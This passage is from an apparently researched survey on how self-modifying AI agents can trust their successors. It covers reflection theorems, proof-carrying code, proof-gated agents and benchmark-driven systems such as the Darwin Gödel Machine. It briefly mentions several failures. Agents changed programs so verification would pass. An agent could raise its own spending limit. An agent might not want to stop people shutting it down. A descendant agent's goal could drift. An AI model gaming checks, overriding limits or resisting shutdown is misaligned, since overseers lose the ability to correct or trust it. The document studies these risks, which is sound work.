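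MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a loophole in a theorem of Alfred Tarski, which states that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth. The procrastination paradox affects this system too, and the loophole has two other drawbacks. First, Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof shows such probabilities exist, but not how to compute them. Second, according to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the system must give zero probability to the claim that its probabilities both are coherent and satisfy a reflection principle stated in its own language. A parent therefore could not use that claim to justify a successor with the same probabilities.

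*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes probabilistic reflection as a partial way around Löb's theorem and accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### Logical induction and trust in one's later beliefs

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a computable alternative, logical induction, in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates for longer. The usual justification for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. By this standard, it is irrational to be unsure of the trillionth digit of π, because a bookmaker who had calculated it could always win. Logical induction requires only that no betting strategy can easily exploit the probabilities, taking into account both how complicated the strategy is and how much computation it needs.

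Logical induction has a self-trust property. Suppose today's version gives each possible value of the trillionth digit a probability of 10%, and next year's version will have had time to calculate more. If today's version learns that next year's will give the digit 7 a probability of 90%, it should now give 7 a probability of about 90% too, even without knowing what next year's version will calculate or how. An agent that relies on proofs cannot have this kind of trust because of the Löbian obstacle.

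However, the property holds only in the limit, so agreement gets closer the longer the process runs but is not guaranteed on any particular day. Payor understands the guarantee to be that errors, even ones caused by an adversary, add up to a finite total over infinite time. This is little help to an agent deciding whether to replace itself now, because a single early mistake may be irreversible. Logical induction is also far too slow for practical use.

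### Understanding Trust

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement to prove that every action achieves a goal. Their agents maximize expected utility, and they ask whether such an agent would ever prefer to modify itself. One decision point trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to change what happens there. The definition also applies between different agents. A person may have reason to trust an AI system in this sense, and a system that trusts people in this sense would not want to stop them from shutting it down.

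In their model, a policy π assigns an action to each possible observation, which includes the agent's memories. A self-modifying action forces the agent's choice at one or more other observations. Suppose a robot's policy is to solder a wire on Monday and work on Tuesday, but the new wire makes it rest on Tuesday instead. An observer sees it solder and then rest. The robot could produce the same behaviour without self-modification by pretending to solder on Monday and choosing to rest on Tuesday.

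The second policy is the effective policy of the first, written eff(π). To find it, one replaces each self-modifying action with an imitation that looks the same from outside and writes the choice that the modification would have forced directly into the policy, repeating this until no self-modification is left. Demski and colleagues assume that the procedure always ends and gives a single result, which excludes endless loops of modifications and modifications that might fail.

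### Updateless decisions

The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

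½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is simply a loss of $10.

An agent that decides based on its current information will refuse to pay at that point. If it knows about the game beforehand, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it gains nothing from rewriting itself.

An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses an action separately for each observation, picking the one with the highest expected utility while remaining uncertain about what it does at other observations. An agent using the later version, UDT 1.1, compares the expected utility E[u | π] of all possible policies under its initial beliefs and adopts the best policy.

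### Theorem 1

The first result concerns UDT 1.1. It needs one assumption, policy fairness, under which the utility of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | π₁] = E[u | π₂].

Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an environment that punished agents for leaving themselves alone would give any agent a reason to change.

Theorem 1 states that under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof starts with an arbitrary self-modifying policy π.

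1. The policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so there is nothing left to replace in it, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
2. The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy.
3. By policy fairness, E[u | π] = E[u | eff(π)].

Thus, for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy that does not modify itself, so no self-modifying policy can be better than all the others.

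"Never strictly prefers" allows ties. The agent neither gains nor loses by soldering its circuits, and the theorem does not determine which of two equally good policies it adopts.

Policy fairness also excludes a common reason for self-modification, which is to save computation. An agent that replaces a slow search routine with a fast one gives the same answers with less computation, but in this model choosing an action takes no time, so the faster routine brings no benefit. The Gödel machine was designed to find this kind of improvement, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent with a slow computer would leave itself unchanged.

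Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with UDT 1.1 for another reason. It settles every choice in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a choice it will make later. But no powerful agent could work out in advance what to do in every possible situation, and under the Vingean principle its trust in its later choices must not depend on doing so.

### One decision at a time

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets the first press before the second. It knows which attempt it is making. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it presses green on the other attempt with probability g, the expected value is 10g dollars for pressing green and 5(1 − g) dollars for pressing red, so it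 presses red when g is less than one third. If it does this on both attempts, it receives $5 instead of $10.

Such an agent has a good reason to modify itself. If it could press green on the first attempt and rewire itself to press green on the second, it would be sure of $10.

Demski and colleagues exclude these cases with an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π*, then at every observation the agent also considers the single action that π recommends at least as good as its own. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but the agent considers green the worse action on each attempt.

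Theorem 2 states that under policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. By policy fairness, eff(π*) is as good overall as π*. By policy coordination, the action that eff(π*) recommends at that observation is then at least as good as the self-modifying one. Since eff(π*) never recommends self-modification, the agent has an alternative that is at least as good, which contradicts the strict preference.

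Here too, Demski and colleagues criticise their own result. It depends mostly on policy coordination, which they describe as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The agent never examines how it makes decisions, so the theorem does not explain why it should trust those decisions.

### Reasoning about one's own decision rule

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from assumptions that require the agent to reason about its decision rule. It considers only self-modifications that force a single choice at one other observation and cannot set off further ones. The other assumptions are these:

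- Forcing a later choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and making that choice anyway.
- The agent is certain that all its choices are the ones UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know what they are.
- The agent is certain that its best later choice, considered alone, is also the best in combination with its best present action.
- The agent expects "whatever my calculation picks as the best later choice" to be worth at least as much as the best specific choice.

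Suppose the agent could modify itself now to force a later choice. The first assumption implies that this is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a specific choice later. The fourth implies that the agent can expect to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to its own calculation, and the second and third imply that it will carry out that calculation anyway. The modification therefore has no advantage over the best ordinary action.

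This agent trusts its later choices without knowing them, as the Vingean principle requires. But the fourth assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A real player may be confident of finding a good move but usually cannot say exactly how good it will be in advance.

The limit on self-modifications is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed considerably, though perhaps not completely for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change, because some are always still to come.

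### Agents that do not know every logical consequence

The theorems also involve expectations about the agent's own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' framework could handle these without contradiction, but no computer could run it. Demski and colleagues would prefer to build on logical induction, which does not assume that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. They see two main difficulties.

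An updateless agent relies on its initial beliefs, and the initial beliefs of logical induction can be almost anything, so acting on commitments the agent would have made before thinking at all is unlikely to go well. Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees several practice tosses. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. Nobody has yet worked out how to guarantee this.

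The second difficulty is that, for an agent that learns by thinking, an observation has to include its whole state of belief, and a sentence listing all its current probabilities is much longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that extends the probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that with a few further conditions, UDT 1.0 would also tile in this setting.

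### From a motive to a program

All the theorems in *Understanding Trust* concern what an agent would prefer, and they hold for any utility function. If the theorems' other assumptions hold, an agent that values a clean floor and one that values a camera signal have equally little reason to modify themselves.

The theorems also assume that the agent follows UDT. To apply them to an actual system, a programmer would have to show that its code implements the decision rule and that its beliefs satisfy the assumptions. A programming error could still overwrite part of the system, even if the agent had no motive to do so. Ruling that out requires a proof about the code itself.

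## Machine-checked proofs for real program changes

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula described a host computer that receives a program and a proof from an untrusted source. The host checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how they found the proof, so it also works when an agent submits a new version of one of its own parts.

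The procedure has four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each, and it states what the program must make true before it returns.
2. The producer writes the program and proves that it obeys the policy. It derives a logical statement from the code, called the verification condition, which guarantees that the program is safe. For each loop it also supplies an invariant, a statement that remains true every time the loop repeats.
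3. The host derives the verification condition again from the code it has received and checks that the proof establishes it. This prevents the producer from sending a valid proof about some other program.
4. The host runs the program as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

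Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and select network traffic for an application. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than ones that relied on run-time checks or a safe programming language. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

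How much a proof establishes depends on the policy. In another of Necula's examples, a hand-optimized function adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only permitted memory and returns an integer if it finishes. The policy doesn't require the sum to be correct, so a function that always returned zero would also satisfy it.

### A scheduler with a spending limit

Suppose an agent rents computers to run jobs and may spend at most L = $500 a day. Its current scheduler runs one job at a time and starts the next job only if s + c ≤ L, where s is the amount billed so far and c is the maximum price of the next job. The agent proposes a faster scheduler that runs several jobs at once.

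With the old check, the new scheduler could overspend. Suppose the provider has billed $400 and two jobs are waiting, each with a maximum price of $60. The provider bills for a job only when it ends, so the check computes $400 + $60 = $460 for each job and both pass. The total can then reach $520. A sound proof system therefore contains no proof that this version respects the limit.

The agent therefore adds a number r, the money reserved for jobs that are still running. The scheduler starts a job only if s + r + c ≤ L, and then adds c to r. When the job ends with a bill of b dollars, the scheduler adds b to s and subtracts c from r. The policy requires that s never exceed L, and the agent proves this with the invariant

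s + r ≤ L.

At the start of the day, s and r are both zero, so the invariant holds. Starting a job adds c to r, but the scheduler first checks that there is room for it. Ending a job changes s + r by b − c, which is never positive if the provider charges no more than the maximum price. Every event therefore preserves the invariant. Since r is a sum of prices, it cannot be negative, so s stays within the limit.

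The proof covers every order in which jobs can start and end, which no set of trial runs could do. It must also account for the computer's limited integer range, because s + r + c might overflow, as in the binary search. The agent can avoid this by writing the check as c ≤ L − s − r. The invariant keeps the right-hand side between 0 and L.

The proof doesn't show that the new scheduler is useful. A scheduler that never starts a job would also pass, as would one that spends the full $500 on jobs nobody wanted. If the provider adds a late fee, b can exceed c and spending can go over the limit. Another part of the agent might use the same credit card without going through the scheduler. If the agent can write to the memory that holds L, it can raise the designers' limit from $500 to $5,000 without making the theorem false.

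### What has to be trusted

The trusted base of a proof gate is everything that, if faulty, could let a bad change through despite a valid proof. It includes the specification, the checker, the compiler and the hardware.

For the scheduler, the specification consists of the policy s ≤ L and the assumption b ≤ c. If the designers forgot about sales tax, a proof checker will not detect the omission. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker, to verify rules for AI agents that do security work. It lists three things one must trust: Lean's kernel, the correctness of the definitions written in Lean, and the declared assumptions about the outside world.

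The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks proofs, no matter how they were found. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) contrasts this with tools such as Dafny and Verus, where a programmer annotates the code and an automated solver decides whether the required conditions hold, so users usually have to trust the solver as well.

One can also verify the checker. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* that the rules used by the kernel of the prover HOL Light are sound, and that an implementation of the kernel in the language CakeML follows those rules. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a soundness proof like this needs an assumption that goes beyond the logic itself.

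A compiler can introduce errors into a program already proved correct. Theorem provers work with mathematical functions, and a separate step turns these into executable code. Myreen and Owens (2012), in *Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from HOL*, pointed out that users had to trust this step even though the functions and the code are defined very differently. Their translator also produces a proof that its output matches the original function. Necula avoids the problem by proving properties of the machine code directly, but that proof concerns an abstract model of the processor, so a design fault in the chip could still make the program misbehave.

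### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

The scheduler proof needed one invariant and a few lines of arithmetic. But a Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing the search, which requires a formal description of the whole running system.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, rewrote the target theorem in a form closer to working code. They used continuations, a standard device in programming languages that represents the instructions a program has yet to execute. Let u(s, c) now be the expected future utility of running the continuation c from state s. The machine has to find a state s, a time t and a program switchprog such that

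u(s, wait until t, then run switchprog) > u(s, carry on as usual).

As in the original version, both sides use the machine's current utility function, even if the state s contains a different one. But the model of the environment comes from s, because the machine should use what it will have learned by then.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built a virtual machine, or simulated computer, for a programming language whose programs can refer to their own code. They considered it harmless to add a proof searcher to an existing problem solver, because before the first rewrite the searcher only takes up a share of the processing time, perhaps half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. But they warned that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would turn itself into a poor program. A second paper, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), examined the technical difficulties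 further.

In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described the working part of the project, a system called Sleight that let a running program inspect and change its own code, variables and list of pending calls. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. It could cripple itself but not crash the virtual machine.

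The Gödel machine was still under construction. Steunebrink was working on a formal description of each instruction's behavior that a program inside the system could reason about. Löb's theorem was a possible obstacle, and it was unclear how well automated provers would handle code that changes while they reason about it. Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" that one could start such a machine and leave it alone, and expected developers would need to test and correct a growing AI system much as adults do with children.

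### A prover that reasons about itself

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on the logical side of the problem in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, using HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic, and a copy of the same logic defined inside it. For a given statement φ, their software produces a theorem of the form "if the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving this about itself in general. They prove it about the inner logic by assuming in the outer logic that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite size so great that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove there is one.

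Their example is an operating system that can replace itself and must never overwrite a certain file. The designers need to establish only once that the update checker's proofs are reliable, provided the checker never changes. If an update can also change the checker, each version has to establish that the next version's proofs are reliable, and assuming one large cardinal is no longer enough.

To handle this, let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it goes on to accept, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t large cardinals, each bigger than the one before. The operating system installs v only if it has a proof that

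for every t, if C(t) then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's software can prove that, whenever such a proof exists, C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. Trusting the proof requires one more large cardinal, but installing v also uses up one update. The current system must be safe for t + 1 updates and may assume C(t + 1), so it can show that v is safe for the remaining t. This resembles the earlier method with a counter of unknown value. The designers still have to assume C(t) for every t, which follows from a stronger assumption that some set theorists study.

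The software that produces these theorems ran, and its core took about 1,800 lines of code. The self-replacing operating system was only an illustration, and Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system for later. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the project aimed partly to find practical difficulties that the theory had missed, and the most important one came from how HOL handles general types. The next goal was to build toy agents inside the prover.

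Fallenstein and Kumar also describe Milawa, an existing theorem prover that comes closer to a self-modifying proof gate. Milawa can replace its entire proof checker if it receives a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could already prove. The new checker may therefore take larger steps and save time, but it cannot extend what Milawa can prove.

### Amin's gated interpreters

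Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that programs should be free to modify themselves as long as each modification carries a proof. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists built languages in which a program could redefine how the language worked. Such programs were very hard to reason about, and most researchers turned to safer methods. Amin thinks they did so because checking wasn't yet practical. Proof checkers are now practical, and language models can propose a change together with its proof, so users need to trust only the checker.

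Amin's demonstration uses a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), in which each interpreter runs the one below it. A program can propose a change to the rule its interpreter uses to apply functions. The gate accepts the change only with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that programs that already worked keep their results.

In this language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2, while (2 3 4) originally has no meaning because 2 is not a function. One proposal lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts it because (+ 1 2) is still 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result, turning 3 into 6, so it has no valid proof and the gate refuses it. A program can change the gate's own policy, but only through the gate one level up.

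A conservative extension preserves old behaviour even when it is wrong. If the interpreter had a bug that made it compute some sum incorrectly, the gate would also block the fix, because it would change an existing result. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can work.

### Agents that need proofs in 2026

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which agents add to their own tools. An agent that keeps repeating a procedure, such as reading every file in a folder to find unfinished work, can write the procedure as a Lean program and then use it as a tool. Lean checks the program's type, which states the permissions the program needs. A theorem guarantees that an accepted program uses only approved building blocks, so the new tool gives the agent no new authority. The system itself is also written in Lean, and a change to it that breaks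 a proved property does not compile.

Eisenach and colleagues list what each guarantee depends on. The theorem about new tools covers only the building blocks that a program names directly, and it depends on trusting Lean's translation of the source code. The build process prevents agents from forging permissions, but nobody has proved this.

Neural networks seem a poor fit for this approach because nobody can predict everything they will output, so *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks each output. A language model writes an agent program in Dafny, and the program can itself call language models. Each call has a contract that its output must satisfy. If an output fails, the program tries again, and if no attempt produces an acceptable output, it uses a simpler fallback that Dafny has verified. The contract therefore holds whatever the network outputs, even after further training.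 Before the system accepts the program, Dafny must prove that the whole program meets its specification for every valid input.

None of the resulting agents violated their specifications in the experiments. The method succeeded on 97.0% of a set of programs that needed annotations for verification, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. But Banerjee and colleagues note that many nearly useless programs meet the specification, so they choose among the verified programs by measuring performance on example tasks.

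A specification can also allow cheating. Banerjee and colleagues cite agents that were supposed to help prove a program correct but instead made small changes to it so that the proof would succeed. Their specification for this task includes a check that the original program is unchanged.

The agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) rewrites its own tools and methods for proving theorems. Lean checks the agent's proofs, but not whether a rewrite is an improvement, so an agent can use Lean without needing proofs for its self-modifications.

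### Can one prove that a change is beneficial?

Zhang and colleagues turned to benchmarks because they consider it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial, at least without restrictive assumptions.

One reason for doubt used to be that proofs were hard to find. The original Gödel machine's search could take billions of years to find a proof technique of only 20 instructions. AI systems have made this much less of a barrier. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, observe that AI is removing the labor of writing proofs by hand, and that an agent can leave the proof work to a separate AI prover. A gate can use such a prover without trusting it, because the kernel rejects any incorrect proof.

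The benefit of some changes is also easy to state. A change is beneficial if the new routine returns the same results in fewer steps and saving time does no harm. The AI provers of 2026 may well be able to prove many such facts about ordinary code.

Zhang and colleagues had other changes in mind, such as giving a coding agent an extra tool. Here the difficulty comes before the search for a proof. Let p be the present agent, p′ the version with the tool, and x a task drawn at random from the tasks the agent will face. The claim might be

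E[ score(p′, x) ] > E[ score(p, x) ].

Proving this requires axioms about which tasks will come up, and nobody has a reliable list of those tasks. It also requires a formula for the score. One can write a formula for "the program passes these tests", but it is unclear how to write one for "the user got what they needed". The proof must also account for how the new tool will affect the output of a network with billions of parameters. Fixing 500 tasks, a scoring program and the random numbers the agents use would avoid all three difficulties. The inequality would then be an exact statement about a finite calculation, but the obvious way to prove it would be to run both agents on all 500 tasks, which is a benchmark test.

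Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also consider it hard to prove that a change raises utility when a system learns and the measurements are noisy, so they use statistical evidence instead. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about most changes to present-day agents if "beneficial" means better at open-ended work. Better theorem provers don't alter this, because a proof requires a precise statement. Zhang and colleagues' claim does not apply where designers can state a narrower property, such as the spending limit.

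It is just as hard to define what it means for an agent to keep the same goal. A Gödel machine stores its utility function as a formula in memory, so one can compare the old text with the new, but a language model has no such formula. Requiring the same output for every input would be precise but would rule out any improvement in the answers. Requiring identical parameters would allow changes to the scaffold, but a new prompt can give the same network a very different task.

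### The debate over guaranteed safety

David Dalrymple and colleagues made the general case for formal guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The main advantage of a proof is that it covers situations no tester has thought of. This matters most for a capable system that might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

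Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers lie in the physical world. Dickson thought one could at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues partly allows for this, since its guarantees are relative to a model and can be a limit on the probability of harm. But a proof within the model cannot show that the model is good enough, so someone still has to show that another way.

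More recent work makes narrower claims. Ciliberto and colleagues require a Lean proof for each action an agent takes, rather than for each change to its code as in the earlier systems. In their main example, a travel agency's AI agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. Before each booking or message, the agent must prove that these conditions will still hold. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and carries out the action, and the agent has no other access to the money or the passport.

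Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold whatever the agent does, even if it is hostile or a malicious email has misled it. They treat real-world safety as a separate question, which depends on whether the formal descriptions of the tools are accurate. The contract records who is responsible for each such assumption. This answers Dickson's objection reasonably well for payments and documents, which software already controls. The answer is much weaker for harms such as a gradual loss of human control over AI, for which nobody has a comparable model or specification.

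Even the travel contract requires the hotels to be good, a condition that nobody could write as a formula. The parties choose a language model and a prompt in advance and treat the model's rating as true. If the model gives a bad hotel 8 out of 10, the agent can still produce a valid proof that booking it meets the contract.

An agent under such a contract could rewrite itself freely without weakening the spending limit, because its payments are checked outside its own code. But the limit cannot be used to tell whether the agent's goal has changed, because it would hold whether the agent wanted to please the family or earn commissions for the agency.

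## Replacing proof with benchmark tests

The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber's group used in the 1990s, reviews a learning program's changes to itself at checkpoints and undoes those that did not lead to faster reward. Ren and colleagues trace the method to a 1994 paper on a learner that has a single life and can never return to an earlier moment to try something else.

Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering stated the criterion in 1997 as a chain of inequalities. Let R(t) be the total reward up to step t, and suppose the changes still in force took effect at steps v₁, v₂, … , vₖ. They all stay if

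R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < … < [R(t) − R(vₖ)]/(t − vₖ).

The average reward since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it, and the average since the first change must be higher than the average over the system's whole life. If any of these conditions fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

Suppose a program makes change A at step 400, when it has earned 40 units, and change B at step 700, when it has earned 100. At step 1,000 it has 130 units. It has averaged 0.13 units per step overall, 0.15 since A and 0.10 since B, so the algorithm undoes B and keeps A. If the total has risen only to 190 by step 2,000, the average since A is 0.094 and the overall average is 0.095, so the algorithm undoes A as well.

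The program therefore never accepts a change permanently. Each change also gets credit for whatever happened after it, including the effects of later changes that it made possible. This method needs no axioms about the environment, but the evidence that a change helped is weak, because the program goes through each period only once. If the environment happened to start giving higher rewards at step 400, the program would keep change A even if it had not helped.

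### How the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds new agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang and colleagues can repeat its tests, because its tasks are programming problems that it can reset. It starts with a single coding agent, a Python program around a language model whose parameters never change. This agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each iteration produces one new agent in five steps:

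1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the log of the parent's work on a benchmark task and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts a first set of 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit a codebase, it goes on to 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive then attempts another 140.
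5. The system adds the child to the archive or discards it.

High scores make an agent more likely to become a parent, and existing children make it less likely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a similar rule in a later system. An agent with score α and n working children has the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where m is the average of the three best scores in the archive. Suppose those scores are 50%, 40% and 30%, so that m is 40%. If the best agent already has four working children, its weight is 0.73 × 1/5, or about 0.15. If the agent with 30% has none, its weight is 0.27, so it is almost twice as likely to be the next parent.

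The prompt for the second step is the same throughout the run. On SWE-bench, it contains the parent's code, the log, the parent's attempted solution, and the hidden tests with their results. It also includes instructions to propose an improvement to general coding ability and avoid fixes for a particular problem. The parent has no access to the hidden tests while solving the task, but information from them can reach its children through the proposal.

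### What a child must do to enter the archive

A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the earlier notation, G(p, p′) depends only on p′. Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM as requiring evidence that a new version performs better, but this description fits the search as a whole better than the gate. Agents are compared afterwards, when their scores influence which ones get more tests, which become parents and which one the system reports as its best.

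Even this low bar excludes many children. In the SWE-bench experiment, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code.

A weak gate makes sense here because accepting a bad child does little harm. The DGM keeps the parent, so a bad child only wastes some computing time. When a Gödel machine switches, the candidate takes over and may delete the means of going back. A stricter gate could also have kept the DGM from producing its best SWE-bench agent. Two of that agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that required improvement at every step would have rejected them and ended the lineage that led to it.

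Unlike a proof checker, which can reject a program without running it, the DGM must run each child agent to find out what it does. Zhang and colleagues therefore confine the agents to isolated environments with time limits and keep a record of every change.

Entry to the archive is evidence that an agent has a basic level of skill, and a high score is evidence of more. Neither is evidence that a child agent has the same objective as its parent. Unlike a Gödel machine, the agent has no stored utility function to compare.

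### What the search achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The version of SWE-bench they used consists of real Python project problems that people have checked are solvable. Polyglot has 225 tasks in several programming languages, and most of the tasks involve writing a solution in one file. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

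Many of the changes were ordinary software engineering. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, while later agents could view selected lines and replace specific text. Some agents made several attempts at a task and used another language model to choose the best one.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time. The Polyglot scores in this table are for the smaller set of tasks used during the search:

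| Design | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, each working child replaced its parent regardless of score, and one bad edit made later progress harder. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where agents that code better also get better at editing themselves, accounts for a smaller part of the gain. When the starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot.

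Other tests measured whether the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench used Claude 3.5 Sonnet while evolving. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The evolved agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, although it had never been tested on Polyglot during its evolution.

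The agent that evolved on Polyglot did less well elsewhere. On SWE-bench it reached 24.5%, up from 20.0%. It had evolved with o3-mini solving the test tasks, and other models gained little from it even on Polyglot: Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each gain is about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models, which the SWE-bench results support much better than the Polyglot ones. The scores measure a program and a model working together, so the search can favour a program that compensates for one model's weaknesses but does little for another model.

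These numbers are now out of date as measures of what agents can do. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the program around the model.

### Two simpler designs

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison introduced in 2025, comes closer to the usual idea of a gate. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it the first fully self-referential coding agent, because the program that solves the tasks also edits all of its own code. SICA tests each new version on the whole benchmark, and the version with the highest score so far makes the next edit, so a version that scores lower never takes over. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a subset of SWE-bench.

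The last row of the table above shows the result of using SICA's selection rule, which always builds on the best agent so far, in the DGM. With this rule, the DGM did about as well on SWE-bench as it did when the starting agent made every edit. The rule can leave the search stuck when agents must get worse before they can improve further.

Gödel Agent, published by Xunjian Yin and colleagues in 2024, has no separate check that an edit must pass before it takes effect in the running program. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the agent's main parts as a sensor and an executor, which let the program read and change its own code. The language model uses feedback from the tasks to decide what to change next or whether to reverse a change, so the same program both proposes and evaluates edits. Gödel Agent improved on several language and reasoning benchmarks, but Zhang and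 colleagues point out that the tasks it practises do not always require the skills it needs to modify itself. For example, an agent that gets better at answering questions about a text may be no better at editing code.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM and SICA both treat a good coding score as a sign that an agent will produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in a finished search, they compared its score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 in SICA's search and 0.29 in the DGM's. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the DGM.

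Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), looks at an agent's whole family. Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected performance of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends. HGM estimates this from the tests so far:

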